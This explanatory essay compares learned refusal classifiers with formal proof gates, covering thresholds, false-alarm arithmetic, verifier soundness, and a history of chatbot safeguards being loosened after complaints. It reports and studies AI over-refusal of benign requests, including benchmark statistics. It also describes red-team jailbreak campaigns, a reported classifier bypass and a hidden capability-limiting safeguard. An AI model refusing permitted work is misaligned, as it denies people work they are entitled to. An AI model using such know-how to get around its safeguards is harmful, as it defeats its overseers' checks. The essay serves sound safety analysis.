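# What the loosening of learned refusal classifiers predicts for formal verification gates

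## What does it mean when a refusal classifier or a proof gate blocks an output?

A refusal classifier is a trained model that scores requests to a chatbot, or its answers, for harm and blocks those that score above a threshold. A proof gate releases an AI system's output, or lets its action go ahead, only if a checking program establishes that the output meets a specification, an exact description in a formal language of what the output must satisfy. Both sometimes block work that would have harmed nobody.

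AI companies have repeatedly relaxed their refusal classifiers after users complained of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. No study appears to have tested directly whether that record predicts what will happen to proof gates. Any answer has to start with how the two safeguards decide what to block, because they do so in very different ways.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Chatbots decline some requests because of their own training, but companies also run separate classifiers beside the chatbot. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the classifiers for Fable 5, one of the company's AI models, are built. Staff write rules that separate allowed content from restricted content, develop training examples from those rules, and train a small model on the examples. The classifier's score comes from the numerical weights it learns in training,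 so nobody writes the final test by hand.

The arithmetic of the last step can be very short. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a classifier called a linear probe, which reads the numbers already flowing through the chatbot as it processes each fragment of text. In simplified notation its score is

p = σ(W·ψ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

ψ is the list of internal numbers, W is a list of learned weights, one for each number, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and b, and uses σ to map the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of −3 becomes about 0.05, 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes about 0.95. The probe repeats this as the answer grows. In training, the researchers average the totals over a run of consecutive fragments so that a single odd word does not get a whole conversation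 flagged. The result looks like a probability of harm. The probe learned to estimate it from examples and does not work out what would happen if someone used the text.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* documentation describes filters that sort scores into four bands (negligible, low, medium and high) and let the developer choose the band at which blocking begins. The filter blocks one sample answer that scores 0.954 for dangerous content, in the high band. In another sample, the developer's code tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The answer doesn't seem to harass anyone, but it scores 0.716 for harassment, in the medium band. The filter blocks it because the developer has chosen the strictest setting. If the filter were set to block only high scores,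 it would allow the same answer.

The score measures how likely the content is to belong to a forbidden category, not how bad the consequences would be. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of two sentences, one in which a robot punches the speaker and one in which it slashes the speaker. The first might score higher even though the second might be worse. Google Cloud's version can also use a separate severity score.

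A classifier can err by blocking harmless content (a false positive) or by letting harmful content through (a miss, or false negative). Raising the threshold for blocking releases everything that scores between the old threshold and the new one, harmless and harmful alike, because the classifier has no further information to tell them apart. This reduces false positives, but it adds a miss for every harmful item in that band. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect, and companies sometimes accept more false positives to reduce misses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block.

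This trade-off holds only while the classifier stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier system refused 0.38% of live traffic, while their new one flagged 0.05% and also held up better against people hired to break it. A better classifier pulls the scores of harmless and harmful text further apart, so it can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold can't do.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

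Because harmful requests are rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues measured a block rate of 0.05% on live traffic, or 500 blocks per million requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 requests in a million are truly harmful. If the classifier catches all 20, the other 480 blocks, 96% of the total, fall on harmless requests.

The general rule is a single fraction:

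share of blocks that are justified = (share of requests that are harmful × share of those that the classifier catches) ÷ share of requests blocked.

With the numbers above, the share of justified blocks is 0.00002 × 1 ÷ 0.0005, or 4%. For half of the blocks to be justified, at least one in 4,000 requests would have to be harmful.

Now suppose the company raises the threshold until the number of blocks halves to 250, and the number of harmful requests caught drops from 20 to 15. Five harmful requests get through where none did before. Of the 250 remaining blocks, 235 (94%) are of harmless requests. The company has roughly halved the number of annoyed users, but a blocked request is almost as likely to be harmless as before. Users would complain about blocked harmless requests at nearly any setting, so their complaints are weak evidence that a threshold is in the wrong place.

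### What a proof gate checks

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest general account of checking an AI system's outputs against a formal rule. Its design has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a proof or some other quantitative guarantee that the specification holds in the world model. The guarantee can cover the AI's output instead of the AI, so nobody has to understand the neural network that produced the output. A later defence of the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes this arrangement in practice as a gatekeeper whose checks the AI's outputs must pass before they can reach the world.

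Computers already contain gates of roughly this shape. Linux, the operating system on most servers, lets users load small programs of a type called eBPF into its core, where a bug could crash the machine. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, describe the verifier that inspects each of these programs before the system accepts it. For AI agents, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, built a gate that requires an agent to express each intended action as mathematical constraints, which a solver then tests against fixed security rules. They report no successful attacks and no false positives, with an average of 0.44 milliseconds for the core calculation. The tests covered two staged scenarios, a money transfer and an attempt to leak data, so the zeros say little about messier work. (The agent itself does the translating,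 which puts a learned step inside the formal one.)

Every such guarantee rests on assumptions about the axioms, the input facts and the checking software. Wu and colleagues assume, for instance, that the agent cannot go around the gate, alter the solver or rewrite the rules. The checking software can be small because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough. An untrusted AI can therefore write the proof, since a bad proof fails the check.

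A false assumption does more damage because it can let the checker prove false statements. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, a 2025 paper, describes a search function whose contract, the stated promise that the checker relies on, guarantees a result between two given positions. When the positions are adjacent, no such result exists. The checker assumes the contract holds anyway, and because anything follows from a contradiction, it proves a plainly false statement about the program.

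Many gates check outputs with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The gate gives the solver a description of the output and has it search for values that would make the output break the specification. If the solver establishes that there are none, the output is proved. If it finds some, they form a counterexample, a concrete case in which the output breaks the specification, and the output is refuted. If it runs out of time or gives up, the output is undecided. A proof gate in the strict sense blocks both refuted and undecided outputs. None of these verdicts is a score that the gate could compare with a threshold.

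A proof covers only what the specification states. A gate that only caps the size of refunds will still release a refund within the cap to the wrong customer. Some rules can hardly be stated formally at all. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend on all sorts of facts about the world. Proof gates therefore suit code, payments and permissions much better than conversation.

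### A safe refund that a simple checker cannot pass

Suppose a shop uses an AI system to write its refund functions, and a gate must pass each one before it goes into use. Purchases cost between $0 and $100. The specification requires that a refund never fall below $0 or rise above $100. The AI system submits this:

    fee = the smaller of $5 and the price paid
    refund = price paid − fee

The function is safe. Someone who paid $60 gets $55 back, and someone who paid $3 gets nothing. But suppose the gate uses a very simple checker that records only the lowest and highest values each quantity might take. With a price between $0 and $100 and a fee between $0 and $5, it calculates that the refund lies between −$5 and $100. Since −$5 breaks the rule, the checker cannot pass the function. A refund of −$5 would need a price of $0 together with a fee of $5, which never happens, but the checker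 doesn't record how the two quantities are related.

If the function instead always charged a $5 fee, a customer who paid $3 would owe the shop $2 for returning the goods, which is a real violation. The simple checker again computes a possible refund of −$5 and blocks, so it raises the same alarm for the good function and the bad one.

A gate is sound if everything it accepts satisfies the specification, given the gate's assumptions. The simple checker is sound because the true refund always lies within the range it calculates. A gate is complete if it accepts everything that satisfies the specification. The simple checker is not complete, because it rejects the first refund function, which satisfies the specification. A stronger checker that tracks the fact that the fee never exceeds the price would prove the first function correct and refute the second, with the $3 purchase as its counterexample.

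Giving up detail in this way is often deliberate. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50. The claim doesn't specify the exact temperature, but it can still be accurate, which is what a guarantee needs. However, some safe things will look unsafe under the coarser model.

### Rice's theorem

Improving the checker can't make it settle every case for programs in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can take an arbitrary program and always correctly determine whether it has a given behavioural property, unless every program has that property or none does.

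The refund rule shows why. For any program A, we can write a refund function that runs A and then pays out −$5. This function breaks the rule if A finishes, but not if A runs forever, because then it never pays a refund. A checker that judged every refund function correctly would therefore determine, for any program, whether it finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already shown that no program can solve.

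An automatic checker for arbitrary programs must sometimes accept a bad program, reject a good one, or fail to return an answer. A sound gate never accepts a bad program, so it must sometimes reject a good one or give no answer.

Rice's theorem does not make any particular program unprovable, and it does not apply to outputs drawn from a finite set. The shop's refund function takes a price in whole cents from 0 to 10,000, so a checker could try all 10,001 prices. A gate's owner can also require a proof with each submitted program, so the gate only has the easy job of checking it, though the submitter may still fail to find a proof. In daily use, limits on time and solver technique probably leave more cases unsettled than Rice's theorem does.

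### A rejection is not a refutation

Soundness means only that a proof gate never wrongly accepts an output. A gate that blocked everything would therefore be sound, though useless. A block from a sound gate doesn't show that the output is bad, because the block may reflect a true violation or only a failure to find a proof.

Engineers who verify software deal with this constantly. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, part of the guide to a tool that verifies programs in the SPARK language, lists six reasons a proof may fail. The first column below gives AdaCore's labels, and the last column applies them to a gate.

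| Label | Why the proof failed | What a block would mean at a gate |
|---|---|---|
| CODE | The code is wrong | A true violation |
| ASSERT | The required property is itself incorrect | The specification demands something people did not intend |
| SPEC | The program lacks statements that the proof needs | A missing fact, or a missing step in the argument |
| MODEL | The tool cannot yet reason about some feature | No proof found |
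| TIMEOUT | The prover ran out of time | No proof found |
| PROVER | The prover is not clever enough | No proof found |

Only the first row describes a fault in the code. A gate can block useful work because it could not find the proof, because the specification is stricter than people intended, or because the facts supplied to it were wrong or missing. The list does not show how often each reason occurs, so it cannot be used to estimate how many blocks at a real gate would be mistaken.

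### Three causes of blocked useful work

A verifier can fail to prove a very simple truth. Setting the last binary digit of a whole number to zero never makes the number larger (7 becomes 6, and 6 stays 6). The guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives three ways of stating this. Dafny proves one easily and another with about seven times the computing effort, but it cannot prove the version that mixes ordinary integers with strings of binary digits. Solvers also make arbitrary choices as they search, and the guide warns that a program may verify once and then fail after a small change. The programmer can often fix a failed proof by supplying a step of the argument. The documentation of Verus, another program verifier, explains that its solver cannot try every possible equation, so a proof may start working once the programmer writes down the one it needs. More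 time helps only sometimes. AdaCore distinguishes provers that reached their limit from provers that gave up early, and raising the limit does not help the second kind.

When a specification is too strict, the gate blocks acceptable outputs even though it works as designed. Suppose the shop's rule caps each refund at the price paid, and a manager wants to add $5 to a full refund because the parcel arrived damaged. The payment correctly fails the check, and more computing won't change that result. Specifications tend to be strict because what people care about is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss safety conditions that aim to be "sufficient (but not necessary)" for safety. They also suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how dangerous the molecules may be. A tight limit would block the kind of work that led to captopril, a blood pressure drug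 that, according to Anthropic, scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Wrong or missing facts can make a proof gate block a legitimate output even when its deduction is correct. If the shop's payment record shows $0 for a customer who paid $60, a gate that caps refunds at the recorded amount will refute a legitimate refund of $55. If the record instead shows $600, the gate will prove a refund of $500 acceptable. The gate is still sound in both cases, because soundness only guarantees that its conclusions follow from its assumptions.

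The verdict alone is not always enough to identify the cause. Suppose the shop's fee calculation sits in a separate function whose contract guarantees only a fee between $0 and $5. AdaCore's tool does not look inside the functions that a program calls, so it would have only that contract to work with. A solver could then return a counterexample with a price of $0 and a fee of $5, which would look like a refutation of the refund function. But running the function on a price of $0 gives a refund of $0, so the counterexample cannot occur. The gate blocked the function because the contract lacked one line stating that the fee never exceeds the price.

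## How were chatbot refusals loosened, and what changed each time?

A company can loosen a refusal classifier in four ways. Suppose a pharmacy student asks how a plant toxin stops the heart, and the classifier blocks the question. The company could make the classifier more accurate by retraining it to tell textbook questions from requests for laboratory methods. It could shrink the safety margin by raising the threshold above the student's score. It could rewrite the policy the classifier enforces so that textbook toxicology is allowed. Or it could open the subject to vetted users, checking the student's credentials and lifting the block for that account.

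The student gets an answer in every case, but the side effects differ. Retraining may release nothing dangerous. A higher threshold releases every request with a similar score, whatever its purpose. A new policy opens a subject to everyone, including people who mean harm, while vetted access opens it to a short list of people, so the risk is choosing the wrong ones. Companies often use several of these methods at once and rarely say how much each contributed.

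### Complaints in 2023 and 2024

The early complaints are history now, because companies have since replaced the models that provoked them. They mostly concerned refusals that came from a chatbot's own training, with no separate classifier involved. As Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *RefusalBench*, the first test set devoted to the problem was XSTest, a collection of 250 hand-written safe prompts. Models refused some of them because the wording resembled something unsafe. (A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for instance, contains a violent verb and no violence.)

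OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. It compared 32 models and found that those with stronger safety alignment also tended to refuse harmless requests more often, which suggests that developers at the time were mostly trading one error for the other. Refusal rates also differed widely between companies. In a comparison of four models on questions about controlled substances, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%, while a model from Mistral tried to answer every one.

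Developers then began advertising low refusal rates. According to Weidener and colleagues, the leading ones now compete openly to reduce over-refusal and claim a lower rate with each model generation, but no shared evidence supports those claims for scientific work.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

The best-measured changes were to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose training examples are based on a set of written rules called a "constitution". In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype tuned for robustness. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, 183 active participants failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions.

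The prototype refused almost half of its traffic, too much for a commercial chatbot, so the team reworked it. They greatly expanded the list of harmless content in the rules, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. The reworked version, which still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also blocked more of a sample of participants' attacks than the prototype had, although the participants had written those attacks to beat the prototype.

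The team searched for the classifier thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. One limit was an increase of at most five percentage points on OR-Bench, a test set that researchers had built to measure over-refusal, so the test set restricted how strict the classifier could be.

A version with narrower rules, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, the figure people usually quote. That was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said in its February 2025 post on the work that the increase was not statistically significant. This version also increased the compute needed to answer by 23.7%. In a public demonstration that month, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. That is weak evidence that fewer refusals had made the system easier to break, because an automatic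 grader told participants which answers counted as harmful, and real attackers don't have that help.

The successor appeared in January 2026. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public summary, the company calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded chatbot, counted in conversations, under rules about chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged over a month of live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also give a comparison on a common measure, with the old design rebuilt by the same team:

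| System | Computing overhead (old system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
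| Linear probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

On this measure refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, though even here the systems guarded different models in different weeks. The evidence for the saving in computing is much stronger. If the old overhead was the 23.7% measured in 2025, then 3.5% of it is about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic states. The final design refuses slightly more than the one before it, which the team accepted because the new system used an eighth of the computing and seemed harder to break.

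The robustness figures are based on few events. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final one. If the final design were no stronger than the old, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The organisers had also made the later campaign easier for attackers, with sample questions and larger prizes, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

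### Fable 5's launch and the safety margin

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic says the safeguards it tightened for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 were meant to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses and leave others alone. It started with broader restrictions on Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic says it deliberately launched that model with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests suggested the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon.

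Blocked requests went to a less capable model, called a fallback, which at launch was Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing* guide describes the safeguards as "tuned first for robustness" and warns that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. The fallback probably made such a broad block tolerable, since a false alarm gave the user a weaker answer instead of no answer. It also let Anthropic release the model without waiting for a finer classifier, which the company says would have caused a delay of weeks or months.

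Users still complained that the classifiers blocked too much. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task. SC Media reported similar complaints from security researchers and quoted Anthropic's admission that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Some blocks must have been baffling, since a user can trigger one with text they never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

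Much of this blocking was intended. Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin reduces misses and also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. Shrinking it therefore lets the next jailbreak start closer to the dangerous material, even if every newly allowed request is innocent.

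### Safeguards that users could not see

The first reversal came within two days of the launch and was mainly about disclosure, not over-refusal. Anthropic had written in the system card, the technical document released with the model, that Fable 5 would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its help without telling the user. AI researchers objected strongly, including some safety researchers who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible (Fortune, 2026).

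Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces the company's explanation that it made the safeguard invisible to ship quickly. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower, with very few false positives.

By that reasoning, the change users demanded would make false alarms more common, and an Anthropic spokesperson warned Fortune that users might see more of them while the company refined its classifiers. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals, but public pressure only led the company to disclose them. Its help page still lists a narrow set of restricted tasks, including AI chip design, and requests for them now visibly fall back to an Opus model.

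### A stricter cyber classifier

On June 30 Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifier after a reported bypass. It trained a new version that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that this version would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic made the change even though its own tests had shown that many weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had exposed no dangerous ability unique to Fable 5.

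Anthropic later published a post that made clearer how much harmless work the classifier was meant to stop. The post sorts cyber requests into four categories. Anthropic aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It does not aim to block benign work, such as debugging. The fourth category is low-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked "a large fraction" of them as a safety margin.

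### The August change to biology

The largest loosening came on August 7. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, taking comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier on new data built from the revised constitution. In its testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

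The change combined three of the four means. The new policy allows benign uses that the old classifier had caught. Anthropic says the classifier also got better at separating benign requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. The safety margin shrank too, and Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving so that many requests formerly inside the margin now pass. Anthropic did not say how much of the 85% came from each.

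It also didn't publish how often the classifier missed harmful requests, before or after the change. It reports having verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring, but it gives no rate. Suppose the launch classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 10 of them from people seeking dangerous help. An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks, but that figure doesn't show how many of the 10 are still among them. If the new classifier still catches all 10, the company has removed 850 false alarms with no loss of safety. If catches of dangerous requests also fell by 85%, eight or nine of the 10 now get through.

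It is unclear what the 85% cut covers. In August the figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September introduction of the next version, applies it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests made up 800 of the 1,000 fallbacks, cutting them by 85% would remove 680, or 68% of the total. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all of the fallbacks were elementary and harmless. That is possible, given how broad the launch classifier was, but Anthropic has not published the breakdown.

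### New cyber rules and access for vetted users

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards too. It told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, and attributed this partly to a more precise classifier and partly to a change in what it allows. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, whereas a few months earlier Anthropic had intended to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find.

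When a company permits something it used to forbid, the number of blocks falls even if the classifier has become no better at telling good requests from bad. Part of the 60% reduction is therefore due to a policy change. Anthropic also describes the same improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which obscures the policy change, because a block that enforced the old rule was not a mistake under that rule.

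Whether the new rule is less safe is a separate question. Anthropic argues for allowing the search for flaws because defenders gain more from knowing what to repair than attackers gain from the same reports. It still redirects penetration testing and the writing of exploits to Opus models. It also commissioned tests from two outside organisations and found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Those tests concern whether attackers can get past the remaining rules, so they cannot show what attackers will do with a capability that the rules now permit.

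Anthropic let professionals whose work was still blocked apply for vetting, so that those approved could make requests that would otherwise be refused. In its post on cyber safeguards, Anthropic says that legitimate and criminal high-risk security work differ mainly in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the text of a conversation often cannot determine either. Vetting provides that information, which a new threshold or more training could not.

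Anthropic runs two verification programs. The Cyber Verification Program gives vetted defenders models with reduced cyber safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gave its first participants access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards designed for professional research. Its other safeguards stay in place. By November, the company was offering a newer model through both programs, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. OpenAI runs a comparable program for selected life-science institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

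Vetted access leaves the public classifier as strict as before, and may help keep it strict, because the people with the best reasons to complain no longer depend on it. This is an inference, since neither company has published evidence that vetted access reduced complaints.

### Releases that refused more

Refusals did not fall with every release. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, five times each. The prompts come in sets of three that keep the task nearly constant and change the target. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds to an ordinary human receptor (classed as benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a bacterial toxin (dual-use).

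The models included three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that version 4.6 had usually refused. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt.

The researchers measure how well a model separates dual-use prompts from benign ones using Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign prompts. J fell from 0.667 (1.000 − 0.333) for version 4.6 to 0.234 (1.000 − 0.766) for version 4.7. They conclude that the tightening increased over-refusal without improving detection.

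The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second is weaker, because detection was already at 100% and could not rise. All the prompts were plainly worded research requests, so the test could not show whether the stricter version was also better at stopping disguised requests, which is one purpose Anthropic gives for a safety margin. The test also cannot show which safeguard changed, because it measures the model's training and any surrounding filters together. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which the researchers take as a sign that a filter was at work.

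A company can choose a different balance. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the benign prompts and 81.7% of the dual-use ones, separating the two better than any other model tested. It also answered, at least in part, nearly a fifth of the requests in the riskiest group, though these too had a legitimate research framing.

Anthropic has since extended fallbacks to models below Fable. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company matched the safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5 to their greater abilities, so a narrow set of higher-risk requests either falls back to another model or is blocked outright. Part of the apparent long-term loosening is therefore a cycle in which Anthropic releases a more capable model with stricter safeguards and then relaxes them. Even after August, Fable 5 blocked far more biology requests than the narrowly targeted safeguards of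 2025 were meant to block.

### Better accuracy or a concession?

Most of this loosening may have been better engineering rather than concessions to complaints. A new classifier that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds gives users more answers without making anyone less safe. Checking whether this happened requires figures for both false alarms and missed harmful requests for each change, and companies usually publish only one.

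| Change | What moved | Effect on blocking | Evidence about missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype to reworked version (2025) | Policy, threshold, classifier | Traffic refused fell from about 44% to 1.74% | Fewer sampled attacks succeeded |
| Successor to Constitutional Classifiers (January 2026) | Classifier | Traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.050% | Fewer vulnerabilities per attempt |
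| Hidden safeguard made visible (June 2026) | Disclosure | Company warned of more false alarms | None |
| Fable 5 cyber classifier (June 30) | Classifier, made stricter | More harmless coding requests flagged | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| Fable 5 biology classifier (August 7) | Policy, classifier, safety margin | Fallbacks fell by about 85% | General assurance, no rate |
| Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards (September) | Policy, classifier | Interventions per session fell by about 60% | No critical jailbreak found |
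| Verification programs (2026) | Who may ask | Vetted users reach blocked subjects | None |

The objection is strongest for the successor to Constitutional Classifiers, where refusals, compute use and successful attacks all fell. It also applies to some extent to the reworked 2025 version. For the biology change, it is plausible but unproved. A classifier that blocks almost a whole field leaves much room for improvement, and Anthropic describes real work on the rules and training data. But Anthropic also moved the boundary into the safety margin, which is a concession by its own account of what the margin is for. For the September cyber change, the objection is partly wrong, because Anthropic itself credits a new permission.

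A company with a more accurate classifier still has to choose how to use it. Anthropic could have kept the number of biology fallbacks high and caught more disguised requests, or caught as many as before and annoyed fewer people. It chose the second. That may well have been right, given how many blocks fell on students and patients, but complaints can influence that choice even when no safeguard gets worse.

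The order of events is not enough to show how far complaints caused any of these changes. Anthropic had already planned to refine the biology classifier, so some loosening would probably have come without the jokes. But it presented the September changes as a response to customers' feedback, and it tells users on its help page that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it to narrow the safeguards. The clearest case of cause and effect is the reversal on hidden safeguards, where an outcry, an apology and a new policy all came within a week.

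Some reports led to stricter refusals instead. Within weeks of one reported bypass, Anthropic tightened its cyber classifier, having acknowledged in advance that this would have downsides for users. It also opened a program through which researchers can submit further jailbreaks. Reports of wrongly blocked questions will probably still outnumber reports of bypasses, because people notice at once when a harmless question is blocked, while someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it.

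Most of this evidence comes from one company's own announcements. It supports the claim that complaints lead to change, but not that the change always reduces safety. Some changes made a classifier better at both blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones, and one brought disclosure and probably more blocking. The biggest change cannot be judged because Anthropic has not published the miss rates.

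## Does blocked work push owners to loosen a proof gate as it did with classifiers?

Users notice at once when a refusal classifier wrongly blocks them, but nobody can identify a poisoning that it prevented. A blocked user may also find a rival chatbot that answers. A company that tracks complaints and customer numbers will therefore see many reasons to loosen the classifier and few to keep it strict.

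Whether blocked work would also push owners to loosen a proof gate depends on how much of the classifier pattern still holds when a written rule blocks a program.

### Visible costs and unseen benefits

In *I used to love Claude, but the latest models are slowly ruining it*, the technology writer Grush (2026) complains that Claude increasingly reads sinister intent into ordinary requests. Grush was already considering a move to Google's Gemini because it was better value, but had stayed because Claude was better at following long conversations. This is one person's account, but it suggests that refusals can matter to a customer who already has another reason to leave.

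Even a few blocks can cause trouble. Fortune reported that Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard it reversed in June to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, though critics objected mainly to the secrecy.

The benefit of a block is harder to see, and often goes to someone who isn't a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure in which companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, many of which fall on third parties. It adds that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first.

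Public comparisons turn refusals into a competitive disadvantage, because a buyer who looks only at the scores will mistake a more cautious model for a weaker one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how testers dealt with Fable 5's fallbacks. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores that included the fallback model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Evaluators on another test, Agents' Last Exam, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks.

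Competition doesn't always lead companies to loosen safeguards for everyone. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had trained a model to refuse fewer high-risk security requests but offered it only through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security users.

Sometimes a miss hurts the company more than false alarms do. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody until July 1. The episode also led to the stricter cyber classifier of June 30. As far as Anthropic's account shows, nobody had used the bypass to attack anyone. For a few weeks, the government's response to a possible harm outweighed the complaints of blocked users.

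### How much a refusal costs

The best measurement of how refusals affect users comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. Answering some risky requests at random could test whether those users stay longer, but a company would have to deliberately answer requests that its policy forbids. Companies that build products on someone else's model can't run this experiment because they don't control when the model refuses.

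Kireyev's method relies on chatbots choosing their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. In one log, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Chance probably decided which user got the episode, much like random assignment in an experiment.

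The data came from two public collections of conversations covering 15 models. An AI judge marked whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and Kireyev kept only conversations whose opening message showed at least a slight sign of risk on OpenAI's moderation tool. The outcome was whether the user wrote again after the first reply. The quantity to estimate was

effect of a refusal = share of refused users who wrote again − share of the same users who would have written again if the model had answered.

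Nobody can observe the second share, so Kireyev estimated it by fitting a statistical model to answered conversations. The fitted model predicts how likely a user is to continue after an answer, given the wording and risk score of the opening message. For one of the refused cartoon requests, it predicted a 29% chance that the user would have continued. The user left, so that conversation counts as a shortfall of 0.29. Kireyev averaged the differences between predicted and actual continuation over all refused conversations, then corrected the average for prediction errors, giving most weight to answered conversations that resembled the refused ones.

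There were 19 combinations of model and traffic, of which 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. Seven of these showed a clear loss:

| Model and traffic | Change in users who wrote again, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky requests | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), risky requests | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
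| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), risky requests | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky requests | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

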